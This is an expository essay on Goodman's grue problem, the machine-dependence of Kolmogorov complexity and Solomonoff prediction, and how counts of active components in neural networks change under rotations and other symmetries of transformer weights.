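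Critics answer that people who think in terms of grue can make the opposite claim, that an unexamined emerald would still have been grue and therefore blue. Warren distinguishes two readings of this claim. If they mean that examining an emerald affects its colour, they disagree with everyone else about physics. The success of optics and chemistry in explaining colour then gives us good reason to reject their view, without relying on counts of green emeralds. This assumes that we can trust explanatory reasoning about the rest of the world while questioning a single new predicate. Warren thinks that is legitimate unless everything is always open to question.

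The other possibility is that grue speakers accept all the physical facts but judge similarity differently. Philosophers usually evaluate a claim about what would have happened by considering the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Dorst argues that a grue speaker would count a world where the emerald is unexamined and blue as more similar to ours than one where it is unexamined and green. Warren answers that such a person no longer means the same thing by "similar" and would also run into practical trouble. After $t$, they would prove that a newly found emerald is blue, then look at it and see that it is green.

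That is a fair answer to an opponent who already agrees about the colours of all emeralds, but Goodman asked what to expect before anyone knows them. Some defenders of the counterfactual approach have a more modest aim. As Warren describes Samir Okasha's version, people are entitled to project whichever property they believe would have been there anyway. Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, proposes to admit only "significant" evidence, and Warren notes that on this approach people with opposite counterfactual beliefs have different evidence.

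Ablation tests counterfactuals too, and both accounts of the absolute-value network passed it because there are true counterfactuals about both $h_1$ and $u$.

### A glove that fits

Another suggestion is that the senses break the symmetry between green and grue. A person can tell that an emerald is green by looking, but also needs to know when someone first examined it to tell whether it is grue. Grue speakers might say that they see grue directly, but to keep identifying it correctly in new emeralds after $t$, their eyes or brains would have to change so that they responded to blue light as they used to respond to green. They could insist that, in their terms, our eyes change instead, from detecting grue to detecting bleen.

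Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, works out what it would take to keep up this defence. In one example, emeralds are shaped like left or right hands. An emerald is "reft-handed" if someone examined it before $t$ and it is right-handed, or if nobody did and it is left-handed. A glove that fits one right-handed emerald fits the others, but no glove fits both a reft-handed emerald examined before $t$ and one that wasn't. A defender of "reft" must therefore redescribe the glove as well, then anything that could be used to check the glove, and eventually the whole of science.

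Norton argues that by this stage there may be nothing left to disagree about. Suppose that overnight every length and every duration doubled and every mass halved. The speed of light is a length divided by a time, so its value wouldn't change. Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, has units of mass times length squared divided by time, and it would change by a factor of

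$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.$$

Green light at 550 terahertz would drop to 275 terahertz, which is infrared, but every clock and every instrument for measuring colour would change to match. Gravity aside, no experiment could detect the difference. Norton concludes that "emeralds stayed green" and "emeralds turned infrared" are best understood as two descriptions of the same facts, so we shouldn't expect any theory of evidence to favour one over the other. Anyone who thinks there is a real difference has to accept that there is no scientific way to express it.

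Either some fact distinguishes green from grue, in which case people can use it, or no fact does and there is no choice to make. For real emeralds, Norton's distinguishing fact is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour. People know this only by induction, and Norton agrees that explaining how they know it involves further inductions in gemology and chemistry. This is a version of Hume's problem of induction, and Norton claims only that grue adds nothing to it.

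Transformers contain examples of both of Norton's cases. As far as the architecture is concerned, rotating the residual stream only changes the notation, but the nonlinearity in an MLP layer breaks the symmetry, much as the glove does.

### Changing one's mind as rarely as possible

Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte ask which policy for forming hypotheses reaches the truth most efficiently. In *Means-Ends Epistemology* (2001), Schulte imagines someone examining emeralds one by one, forever. The candidate hypotheses are "all emeralds are green" and, for every number $n$, "all emeralds are grue($n$)", meaning they are green until the $n$th and blue from then on. A good policy should meet three standards.

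- **Reliability.** It eventually settles on the true candidate, whichever that is.
- **Speed.** No other reliable policy settles on the truth at least as early in every case and earlier in some.
- **Few retractions.** The largest number of times it might require a change of mind is as small as possible.

Someone who conjectures green until a blue emerald appears retracts at most once, because the first blue emerald settles the matter. Someone who begins with grue(3) may have to retract twice. If the third emerald is green, grue(3) is false. This person must eventually switch to green, because predicting a colour change forever would mean never reaching the truth if all emeralds are green. A blue emerald after that forces another retraction. Kelly and Schulte proved that conjecturing green is the only policy that meets all three standards.

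The result is the same in the language of grue and bleen, because it depends only on which observations are compatible with which hypotheses. A similar argument supports a version of Occam's razor. Someone who assumes that a detectable particle doesn't exist until an experiment finds it will retract that assumption at most once, while someone who starts by assuming that it exists may have to drop the idea after many failed experiments and then return to it when a better one succeeds. Schulte notes that the same standards can also require physicists to posit hidden particles, so they aren't a general preference for fewer entities.

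The verdict on grue depends heavily on which candidates are on the list. The table gives the largest number of retractions that someone might have to make if they conjecture immediately and handle later evidence as well as possible.

| Candidates | Starting with green | Starting with grue |
|---|---|---|
| Green, and grue($n$) for every $n$ | 1 | 2 |
| Green, and grue with one fixed $t$ | 1 | 1 |
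| The two in the row above, and, for every later date, "green until $t$, then blue until that date, then green again" | 2 | 1 |

Goodman's original example has a single $t$, so it belongs in the middle row, where neither starting point is better. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, points out that waiting until $t$ avoids retractions in this case but leaves you with no answer until then, a serious drawback if $t$ is twenty years away. The same is true of any finite list of dates. Someone who must conjecture at once can start with the grue hypothesis that has the last date on the list and still retract at most once, so starting with green is better only if there is no last date.

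The bottom row is a simple case of an idea from David Chart. If the emerald at $t$ is blue, someone who started with green has to switch to grue, and may have to switch again if the emeralds later turn green. Someone who started with grue switches at most once, because the first emerald that contradicts grue shows which hypothesis is true.

Schulte, in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, accepts Chart's example and argues that it shows the method has no bias towards green. The best conjecture depends on the alternatives as well as the evidence, so the question of what the evidence supports is incomplete until the alternatives are listed. Titelbaum's theorem therefore doesn't apply, because it concerns relations that depend only on the evidence and the two hypotheses being compared. But the method doesn't settle which hypotheses to take seriously, and a preference for green can enter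 through that choice. Even once the hypotheses are listed, a lower maximum number of retractions is no reason to think the next emerald is more likely to be green.

### Simple for a particular learner

*In defense of epicycles*, by the psychologist Endress (2023), argues that formal simplicity generally doesn't predict what people find easy to learn, and that a useful measure of complexity has to start from the operations available to the learner. For example, people notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than they notice that it consists of two identical shapes side by side, even though producing the symmetrical figure takes the extra step of reflecting the copy.

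The same operation can also be easy in one setting and hard in another. Animals readily learn to associate a taste with sickness and a sound with pain, but they have great difficulty associating a taste with pain or a sound with sickness, even though the association is formally the same. Seven-month-old infants who hear syllable sequences such as "ledidi" recognise the pattern in new syllables. But adults failed to learn a repetition pattern of nouns and verbs, such as "town, leg, choose", although they could tell nouns from verbs and could learn repetition patterns made of other categories, such as animals and clothes. A measure that assigns a single complexity to "repeat the last item" can't account for both results.

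Researchers would be reasoning in a circle if they called an operation basic because people find it easy, then explained the ease by saying that the operation is basic. They need independent evidence, such as performance on different tasks. Endress's argument is also about learning, not truth. An explanation that is easy for people to process may still be false, and Endress mentions conspiracy theories as a reminder that people don't reliably prefer simple hypotheses.

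### The world, the learner or the purpose

These proposals differ on whether the better vocabulary's advantage comes from the world, the learner or the purpose of the inquiry. Lewis attributes it to the world, as does Norton when facts about gems distinguish green from grue. Quine's innate similarity, Gärdenfors's psychological dimensions and Endress's primitives attribute it to the learner. So does entrenchment, if a whole community of speakers counts as the learner. Kelly and Schulte attribute it to the purpose of the inquiry, which includes the list of answers under consideration and the goal of reaching the right one efficiently.

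Several proposals fit more than one of these groups. Quine begins with the learner's sense of similarity and expects science to bring it closer to the world. Jackson's diagnosis depends on the world if the counterfactuals must be true, and on the learner if people need only believe them. The argument from the senses concerns the learner, but it works because eyes are physical objects that would have to change at $t$. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, points out that facts about nature can make a class relevant to someone's purpose. Biologists may classify organisms by form and function or by evolutionary history, depending on their interests, but those interests don't affect which organisms share an ancestor.

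For neural networks, the corresponding facts about the world are facts about the network, such as which values a nonlinearity acts on. An analyst can be wrong about these even if the description is convenient. Appeals to the learner are ambiguous, because both the network and the person studying it are learners. A component could be basic for the network but very hard for a person to describe, or the reverse.

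Which vocabulary is better also depends on what it is used for. The single number $u$ is enough to predict the output of the absolute-value network, but an engineer who wants to change how the network handles negative inputs without affecting positive ones needs $h_2$.

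## Kolmogorov complexity and the additive constant

Treating "grue" as a basic word makes it short, and Goodman's argument sets no limit on how much a change of vocabulary can shorten a hypothesis. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a limit that applies when every language compared is a full programming language, so that a program in one can begin by defining another. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits the three with founding algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

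### Shortest programs

For this purpose, a computer is a device that reads a string of 0s and 1s, the program, and either prints another string and stops or runs forever. A universal machine is a computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has a suitable translator. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $s$ on a universal machine $U$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $s$:

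$$K_U(s) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = s\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

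In *Simplicity Bias in Human-generated Data*, Dessalles and Sileno calculate how many bits popular passwords take in a small code they designed, which has six operators such as "repeat" and "increment". The password 111111 takes 8.8 bits: 1 for the repeat operator, 1 for the digit, 2.8 for the number of repetitions and 4 to mark what kind of symbol comes next. 123456 takes 10.4 bits and "lovely" takes 34.5. But "qwerty", the third most popular password on their list, takes 36.5, because none of the operators represents the layout of a keyboard. In a code with the keyboard built in, it would take about as many bits as 123456.

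### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. Since $U$ is universal, there is a translator $x$ such that $U$, given $x$ followed by any program $p$, does whatever $V$ would do with $p$ alone. Now let $p$ be the shortest program that prints $s$ on $V$. Then $x$ followed by $p$ prints $s$ on $U$. The shortest program for $s$ on $U$ can't be longer than this one, so

$$K_U(s) \le K_V(s) + a,$$

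where $a$ is the length of the shortest such translator. Exchanging the machines gives $K_V(s) \le K_U(s) + b$, where $b$ is the length of the shortest translator that lets $V$ run $U$'s programs. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the larger of $a$ and $b$. Neither number depends on $s$, since the same translator works for every program. This is the invariance theorem, and the proof is essentially the one given by Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010).

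Programmers use the same idea when they write a Python interpreter in C. The interpreter may be long, but its length doesn't depend on the program it runs. If the translators take 1,000 bits each and a string has a complexity of ten million bits, switching machines changes the complexity by at most 0.01 percent. Kolmogorov called complexity defined in this way "almost invariant" (quoted in Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis).

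Someone choosing between two accounts needs to know which is simpler, and a small change in each length could reverse the answer. Suppose $s$ is simpler than $r$ on $U$. The two inequalities imply that $K_V(s)$ is at most $K_U(s) + b$ and that $K_V(r)$ is at least $K_U(r) - a$. Subtracting gives

$$K_V(r) - K_V(s) \ \ge\ \big[K_U(r) - K_U(s)\big] - (a + b).$$

So if the gap on $U$ is larger than the combined length of the two translators, $s$ is also simpler on $V$. Otherwise, the theorem does not determine the ranking on $V$.

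### Green and grue in bits

The colours of the first two million emeralds examined can be written as a string, with 0 for green and 1 for blue. One hypothesis is that they are all green. Another is that they are green up to number 1,283,764 and blue after that. A program for the first hypothesis prints 0 two million times. A program for the second must also contain the position of the change and an instruction to switch to 1.

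Dessalles and Sileno give the usual estimates for the number of bits needed to encode a whole number $N$. The encoding takes about $\log_2 N$ bits if something else marks where it ends, and about $\log_2 N + 2\log_2\log_2 N$ if it must include its own end marker. For 1,283,764, the second formula gives $20.3 + 8.7 = 29$ bits. If the instruction to switch takes another 6 bits, the grue program is 35 bits longer than the green one.

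Now build a second machine, $V$, which works like $U$ except that it flips every digit after position 1,283,764 before printing it. On $V$, the program "print 0 two million times" prints the grue sequence. To get the green sequence, a programmer has to add an instruction to flip the later digits back. With $g$ for the length of the shorter program, the estimates are:

| | Length on $U$ | Length on $V$ |
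|---|---|---|
| All green | $g$ | $g + 35$ |
| Green, then blue | $g + 35$ | $g$ |

The translator in each direction is the flipping instruction, which takes about 35 bits, so the two together take 70. The gap on $U$ is 35 bits, too small for the theorem to guarantee that the ranking stays the same. The gap changes from 35 bits in favour of green to 35 in favour of grue, a change of 70 bits, which is the largest the theorem allows.

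A programmer who uses $V$ needs the same 35 bits to describe $U$, just as grue speakers need a date to define "green", so the date hidden inside $V$ does not make it the odd one out. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates the dependence on language with two short Python programs, one that prints zeros forever and one that switches to ones after ten zeros.

Even on $U$, some dates take more bits to specify than others. Doubling a typical $t$ adds only a little more than one bit, and round numbers take fewer bits than their neighbours. A change of colour at emerald number 1,000,000 has a shorter description than one at 1,283,764 because a programmer can write $10^6$.

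### One string at a time

A machine can favour a single string far more heavily than this. Müller's example starts with a million coin tosses, which almost certainly have no short program on an ordinary machine. A new machine prints this string if its program is the single digit 0. If the program begins with 1, the new machine passes the rest to the ordinary machine. The new machine is still universal, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit, but the million coin tosses now have a complexity of 1.

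The same construction works for any finite string. The third analyst used it by naming the whole two-neuron network "abs". The invariance theorem still holds, because the translator that lets the ordinary machine run the new machine's programs contains the million digits.

Sterkenburg's thesis explains why the theorem can seem both powerful and useless. If we fix two machines and then examine longer and longer strings, the difference between the complexities they assign stays below a constant and soon becomes negligible compared with the strings' lengths. If we fix the string first, we can choose a machine that makes the difference as large as we like. It "can be literally anything", as Sterkenburg puts it in the later work.

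Growth rates therefore mean more than individual values. On every universal machine, the complexity of the first $n$ digits of a sequence grows roughly in proportion to $n$ if the digits are random, and no faster than about $\log n$ if a program generates them. But a trained network is one finite object, so anyone measuring its complexity has to choose the language before looking at it, and needs a reason for the choice.

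### Looking for a natural machine

One idea is to use a machine too small to contain a hidden bias towards particular strings. John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, for example, encodes programs in a minimal language of functions as bits, and an interpreter for the language, written in the language itself, takes only a few hundred bits. *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015) runs all the two-symbol Turing machines, a standard model of computation, in order of size. This eventually produces every string, because a machine with as many internal states as the string has digits can write out the digits one by one.

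Requiring small machines rules out the million hidden coin tosses, but the theorem's guarantee is still too weak for the emeralds. If the translators between two small languages took 300 bits each, the theorem would guarantee the same ranking in both only when two hypotheses differed by more than 600 bits. For the grue hypothesis to be that much longer, the emeralds would have to change colour at a number above $10^{170}$, and there are only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Two small languages would probably both rank green first at ordinary dates, because neither has a date built in, but the theorem doesn't show this. There are also many small languages, and which is smallest depends on the notation used to describe them.

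Müller tried to define a machine's naturalness by how hard it is to imitate. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single digit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million digits to imitate the rigged one. As a universal machine reads random digits, the machine it imitates can change with each digit. If this random walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, ordinary machines should come up often and rigged ones rarely, and the frequencies could then be used as weights to average over all machines.

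Unfortunately, Müller proved that the set of all universal machines has no such frequencies. The proof constructs an endless sequence of machines in which the walk leaves the sequence at the $i$th machine with a probability of only $2^{-i}$. The chance of following the sequence forever is therefore at least

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - 2^{-i}\right) \approx 0.289,$$

so the walk can wander off and never return.

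Some restricted sets of machines have stable frequencies, but no one set is the natural choice. Applying any computable permutation of strings to the output of every machine in such a set produces another set with stable frequencies, in which each permuted string has the probability that the original had before. Flipping every digit after position 1,283,764 is one such permutation, so for every set that makes the green sequence more probable than the grue one, another makes the grue sequence more probable by the same amount. A set with stable frequencies that contained both versions of every machine would give the two sequences equal probability, much as the scores of Miller's weather forecasters were equal when averaged over all vocabularies.

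Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constant must fail, because someone always has to decide how strings represent objects. For example, a physicist encoding the state of a box of gas can list the positions first or the velocities first, and any two such encodings differ by a permutation of strings. This argument is convincing for methods that use only strings and machines, but it doesn't rule out methods that use facts about the objects, as Norton did with the glove.

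### Whether the choice of machine washes out

Solomonoff was interested in prediction. If someone feeds $U$ random digits, the chance that they begin with a particular program $p$ is $2^{-|p|}$. Adding this up over all the programs that make $U$ print something beginning with $b$, and leaving out programs that merely extend a shorter one on the list, gives the Solomonoff prior:

$$\lambda_U(b) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}.$$

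Each extra bit halves a program's contribution. If we count only the shortest programs, a 35-bit gap favours green over grue by about 34 billion to one on $U$, and grue over green by the same odds on $V$.

Defenders reply that evidence eventually corrects a bad choice of machine. Forecasts are commonly scored by log loss, which is $-\log_2 q$ bits when the forecaster gave probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a forecaster mixes many hypotheses and gives one of them weight $w$. The mixture's probability for any sequence is at least $w$ times that hypothesis's probability, so the forecaster's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most $-\log_2 w$. If the emeralds are all green, the excess is at most about $g$ bits for someone using $U$ and $g + 35$ for someone using $V$.

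Most of the extra 35 bits for the forecaster who uses $V$ come from emerald number 1,283,765, which is green although $V$ had made blue overwhelmingly likely. After that the two forecasters largely agree. The constant therefore limits how many extra bits a bad machine can add over all time, but it gives no reason, before that emerald, to expect green. Neth points out that long-run convergence does not solve this short-run problem.

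The limit also applies only to forecasters who observe without acting. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions that bring reward. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a high weight to an environment that permanently ends reward if the agent departs from some fixed policy. As long as the policy keeps bringing reasonably high reward, the agent never departs from it, and so never learns that doing so wouldn't end the reward. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, the agent does worse than random guessing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making the agent explore more eases the problem.

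Leike and Hutter also consider excluding such machines by requiring short translators to and from some reference machine. This rule works against another of their examples, a machine that makes the agent indifferent between all actions for $m$ steps, because one of the translators is $m$ bits long. It works less well against the dogmatic prior. If the agent abandons the policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, one translator takes just 10 bits, and the other is short if the policy is easy to describe. Leike and Hutter also object that the rule only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a reference machine.

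### Neth's dilemma and Sterkenburg's doubts

No program can calculate the Solomonoff prior, because some candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. The usual reply is that people can approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply undermines the appeal to convergence.

The Solomonoff priors for different machines converge because each gives positive probability to everything that the others do. Computable approximations needn't do this. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for any computable prior, there is a computable sequence to which it gives probability zero. Each digit of the sequence is the one that the prior makes less likely, given the digits before it. A different approximation might give that sequence positive probability, and two people who use the two approximations could then disagree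 forever. At least one of them must even allow some chance that shared evidence will push them towards maximal disagreement.

One reply is to accept only approximations that agree about what has probability zero. All of them would then rule out some computable pattern in advance, but Solomonoff's method was attractive because it could learn every such pattern. Another reply is that a person's real opinion is the uncomputable prior and the approximation is just a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold an uncomputable opinion, since physical agents can plausibly represent and act on only computable ones.

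Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, questions whether simplicity has much to do with the success of Solomonoff prediction. A standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi claims that Kolmogorov complexity yields an objective version of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument behind such claims: Solomonoff's predictors favour compressible sequences and provably converge on the truth, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth. But one can also describe exactly the same predictors as mixtures that give some weight to every hypothesis a computer can approximate, which is enough to make them converge if one of those hypotheses is true. The proof therefore assumes that the world is computable in this sense and doesn't depend on a preference for short programs.

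In the 2026 work, Sterkenburg adds that every computable prediction method is an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of machine, so the advice to approximate it rules out none of them. This bears on work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who drew a neural network's weights at random and found that the network was more likely to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. Sterkenburg thinks this may be a significant discovery about the bias of such networks, but sees little use in treating that bias as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. Researchers would still have to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

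Kolmogorov hoped that all reasonable machines would give similar complexity values. The thesis argues that even if someone could identify the reasonable machines, they would still have to show that those machines predict better than the others. Dessalles and Sileno instead welcome the dependence on the machine. For them the machine represents what a particular person knows, so a string of digits can be random to a stranger and simple to the person whose phone number it is. This makes sense for psychologists, because they study the learner.

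### Models with real-valued parameters

Minimum description length (MDL), a statistical method developed by Jorma Rissanen, also favors short descriptions but doesn't use universal machines. An analyst chooses a family of models and measures how many bits are needed to encode the data using that family. The invariance theorem doesn't limit how much the result depends on the specific code the analyst uses, and with a carelessly chosen code, the description length depends on how the models are parameterized.

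Suppose each emerald has a flaw with probability $\theta$, independently of the others. A simple code first states $\theta$ and then lists which emeralds have flaws, using shorter codewords for outcomes that $\theta$ makes more likely. The code can't state $\theta$ to infinitely many decimal places, so one analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal steps and uses 6.6 bits to state which step $\theta$ falls in. Another analyst instead uses $\varphi = \theta^2$, the probability that two given emeralds both have flaws, and divides its range into 100 equal steps. Both analysts have the same model, but the second analyst's lowest step covers every $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1, so it can't distinguish a flaw rate of 2 percent from one of 8 percent.

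Stating $\theta$ to within a small width $\delta$ takes $-\log_2 \delta$ bits in the first code and $-\log_2(2\theta\delta)$ in the second, because equal steps in $\varphi$ are unequal steps in $\theta$. The second code takes 3.3 more bits when $\theta = 0.05$ and about 0.8 fewer when $\theta = 0.9$.

The remedy is to match the steps to what the data can distinguish. The Fisher information $I(\theta)$ measures how sharply an observation discriminates between nearby values of a parameter, and with $n$ observations the smallest noticeable difference is about $1/\sqrt{n\,I(\theta)}$. For the flawed emeralds, $I(\theta) = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. By the chain rule, changing the parameter changes the Fisher information in such a way that

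$$I_\varphi(\varphi) = I_\theta(\theta)\left(\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sqrt{I_\varphi}\,|d\varphi| = \sqrt{I_\theta}\,|d\theta|.$$

Any range of models therefore contains the same number of distinguishable steps in either notation. For a well-behaved family with $k$ parameters and a large number of observations, the total description length is approximately

$$-\log_2 p(x \mid \hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log_2 \int \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\, d\theta,$$

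where $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting value. The first term is the cost of the data under the best-fitting model, and the others are the cost of having a whole family to choose from. For the emeralds the integral equals $\pi$, and with 1,000 observations the last two terms come to 5.3 bits, as if there were about 40 distinguishable values of $\theta$. An analyst who uses $\varphi$ gets 5.3 bits as well.

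Normalised maximum likelihood achieves the same independence exactly, for any number of observations. For each possible data set, take the highest probability that any model in the family gives it, then divide by the sum of these numbers over all possible data sets:

$$p_{\text{NML}}(x) = \frac{\max_\theta p(x \mid \theta)}{\sum_y \max_\theta p(y \mid \theta)}.$$

With two emeralds there are four possible data sets. If neither has a flaw, the best choice is $\theta = 0$, which gives that outcome probability 1. If both do, the best choice is $\theta = 1$, which also gives probability 1. If only the first or only the second does, the best choice is $\theta = \tfrac12$, which gives probability $\tfrac14$. These four probabilities sum to 2.5, so the family adds $\log_2 2.5 \approx 1.3$ bits to the code length whichever outcome occurs. The calculation only maximises over $\theta$, so replacing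 it with $\varphi$ can't change any of these numbers.

The analyst still has to choose the family. For some families, such as bell curves whose mean could be anything, the corresponding sum is infinite unless the analyst also chooses a restricted range. The Fisher formula also fails for many neural networks, because different weights can produce the same function. In the two-neuron network, doubling a neuron's input weight and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged, so no data could distinguish the two settings and the determinant in the formula is zero.

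### Languages that are not universal

The proof of the invariance theorem requires that each language can define the other. Sterkenburg notes in the thesis that two codes can each be universal for a class, meaning nearly as good as every code in it, and still differ from each other without limit unless both belong to the class. The class of computable codes is special because it contains codes that are universal for it.

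A list of active neurons or features can't include a translator, because it has no way to express an instruction like "rotate the axes by 45 degrees and then continue". After $N$ non-zero inputs to the two-neuron network, the neuron analyst has counted $N$ active components and the rotation analyst $2N$, so the difference grows with every such input. If each analyst instead wrote the shortest program that prints all the values in their own basis, the program lengths would differ, ignoring rounding, by no more than the length of the code needed to specify the rotation once, however many inputs they included.

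## How component counts change when coordinates change

Translating a program into another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, however much data the program prints. Rotating the axes, by contrast, can multiply the active count on every input. Take a vector with coordinates (1, 0, 0, 0) and apply this rotation:

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\\tfrac12\\\tfrac12\\\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

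The length stays at $\sqrt{4 \times (\tfrac12)^2} = 1$, but the active count rises from 1 to 4 and the sum of the absolute values rises from 1 to 2. Many sparse autoencoders penalise this sum instead of the active count because training requires a quantity that changes gradually. The usual substitute for the count therefore depends on the axes too.

In $d$ dimensions, a rotation can turn a vector with one nonzero coordinate into a vector with $d$ nonzero coordinates of equal magnitude. This increases the number of nonzero coordinates by a factor of $d$ and the sum of their absolute values by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ such vectors, the total counts differ by $(d-1)N$, so no additive constant bounds the difference as $N$ grows.

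The matrix above is its own inverse, so it also turns (½, ½, ½, ½) back into (1, 0, 0, 0). Which axes give the lower count therefore depends on the data. The original axes give the lower count when each input lies along one of them, and the rotated axes do when each input lies along a column of the matrix. If the activations point in all directions equally often, almost every input has $d$ non-zero coordinates whatever the axes, so no choice of axes gives a lower count.

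### What survives a change of coordinates

An invertible matrix $A$ that leaves the active count of every vector unchanged can only reorder and rescale the axes. A unit vector along an axis has one non-zero coordinate, and $A$ maps it to a column of $A$, so every column must have exactly one non-zero entry. No two of these entries can be in the same row, or $A$ would not be invertible. Miller's translation between weather vocabularies changed the number of mistakes because the first column of its matrix has three non-zero entries.

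Other quantities survive more changes. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Its singular values measure how much it stretches space: a matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes relative to the sphere's. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 2, singular values 3 and 1, and two non-zero entries. Turning the input axes by 45 degrees makes all four entries non-zero but leaves the singular values at 3 and 1. Doubling the first column changes the singular values to 6 and 1. The rank is 2 in every case.

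| Quantity | Reordering the axes | Rescaling each axis | Rotation | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active count | same | same | can change | can change |
| Sum of absolute values | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Lengths and angles | same | can change | same | can change |
| Singular values | same | can change | same | can change |
| Rank | same | same | same | same |

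Some methods of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, rely on the row for singular values. They multiply a weight matrix $W$ by a rotation $R$ on the input side. Since

$$(WR)(WR)^\top = WRR^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

the length of each neuron's weight vector and the angles between neurons stay the same, as do the singular values. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prove that this holds however many times an engineer merges such a rotation into the weights, provided that the rotation and the arithmetic are exact. The default setting in one popular software library only approximates a rotation, and repeated merging can then shrink the singular values.

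Rank is the most robust quantity in the table but the least informative. Four inputs that each activate a different one of four components give an activation matrix of rank 4, and so do four vectors chosen at random. Rank can show how many dimensions a network uses, but not whether it uses only a few of them at a time.

### The residual stream

An analyst can describe activations in any coordinates. In some parts of a network, the analyst can also rewrite the weights to use the new coordinates without changing the architecture or the output. Such a change is a symmetry of the network. Where one exists, the architecture gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates to the new ones.

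Rotating the residual stream and the matrices around it preserves a model's output only if the normalisation step allows it. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, up to a constant. A rotation $Q$ doesn't change lengths, so it makes no difference whether one rotates before or after normalising:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(xQ) = \frac{xQ}{\lVert xQ\rVert} = \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\,Q = \text{RMSNorm}(x)\,Q.$$

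Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this to prove that the rotated model gives the same output. They multiply the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, and every matrix that reads from the stream by $Q^\top$. The stream now carries $xQ$ instead of $x$. A layer that reads it computes $xQQ^\top W = xW$ (leaving out the normalisation), so its nonlinearity receives the same numbers as before. A layer that added $z$ to the stream now adds $zQ$, and the total is $(x+z)Q$. The last matrix, which produces the predictions, cancels the remaining $Q$.

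Normalization can single out particular directions in two ways. RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate, and unequal scales would single out the axes. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, first absorbs these scales into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns the model into one that uses RMSNorm.

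SliceGPT uses the free choice of rotation to make language models smaller. It rotates the activations so that the axes follow the directions of greatest variation, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. This removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99 percent of its performance on standard tasks. So the number of residual stream coordinates a model can do without also depends on the rotation.

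The symmetry shows only that the architecture has no privileged basis. Training may still create one, and Elhage and colleagues (2023) found that it does in the residual stream.

### Inside an attention head

To decide how much one token should draw on another, an attention head computes a query vector for the first and a key vector for the second, then takes their dot product:

$$s_{ij} = (x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^\top = x_i\,W_QW_K^\top\,x_j^\top.$$

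An attention head's scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_Qg^{-1}$ and $W_K$ with $W_Kg^\top$, for any invertible matrix $g$, leaves this product unchanged. The number of non-zero coordinates in a query vector therefore depends on the choice of $g$, while the rank of $W_QW_K^\top$ does not. The head then averages the tokens' value vectors, weighted by the scores, and another matrix writes the result to the residual stream. Because averaging is linear, that matrix can undo any invertible map applied to the value vectors. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list both symmetries and add that reordering the heads is a third.

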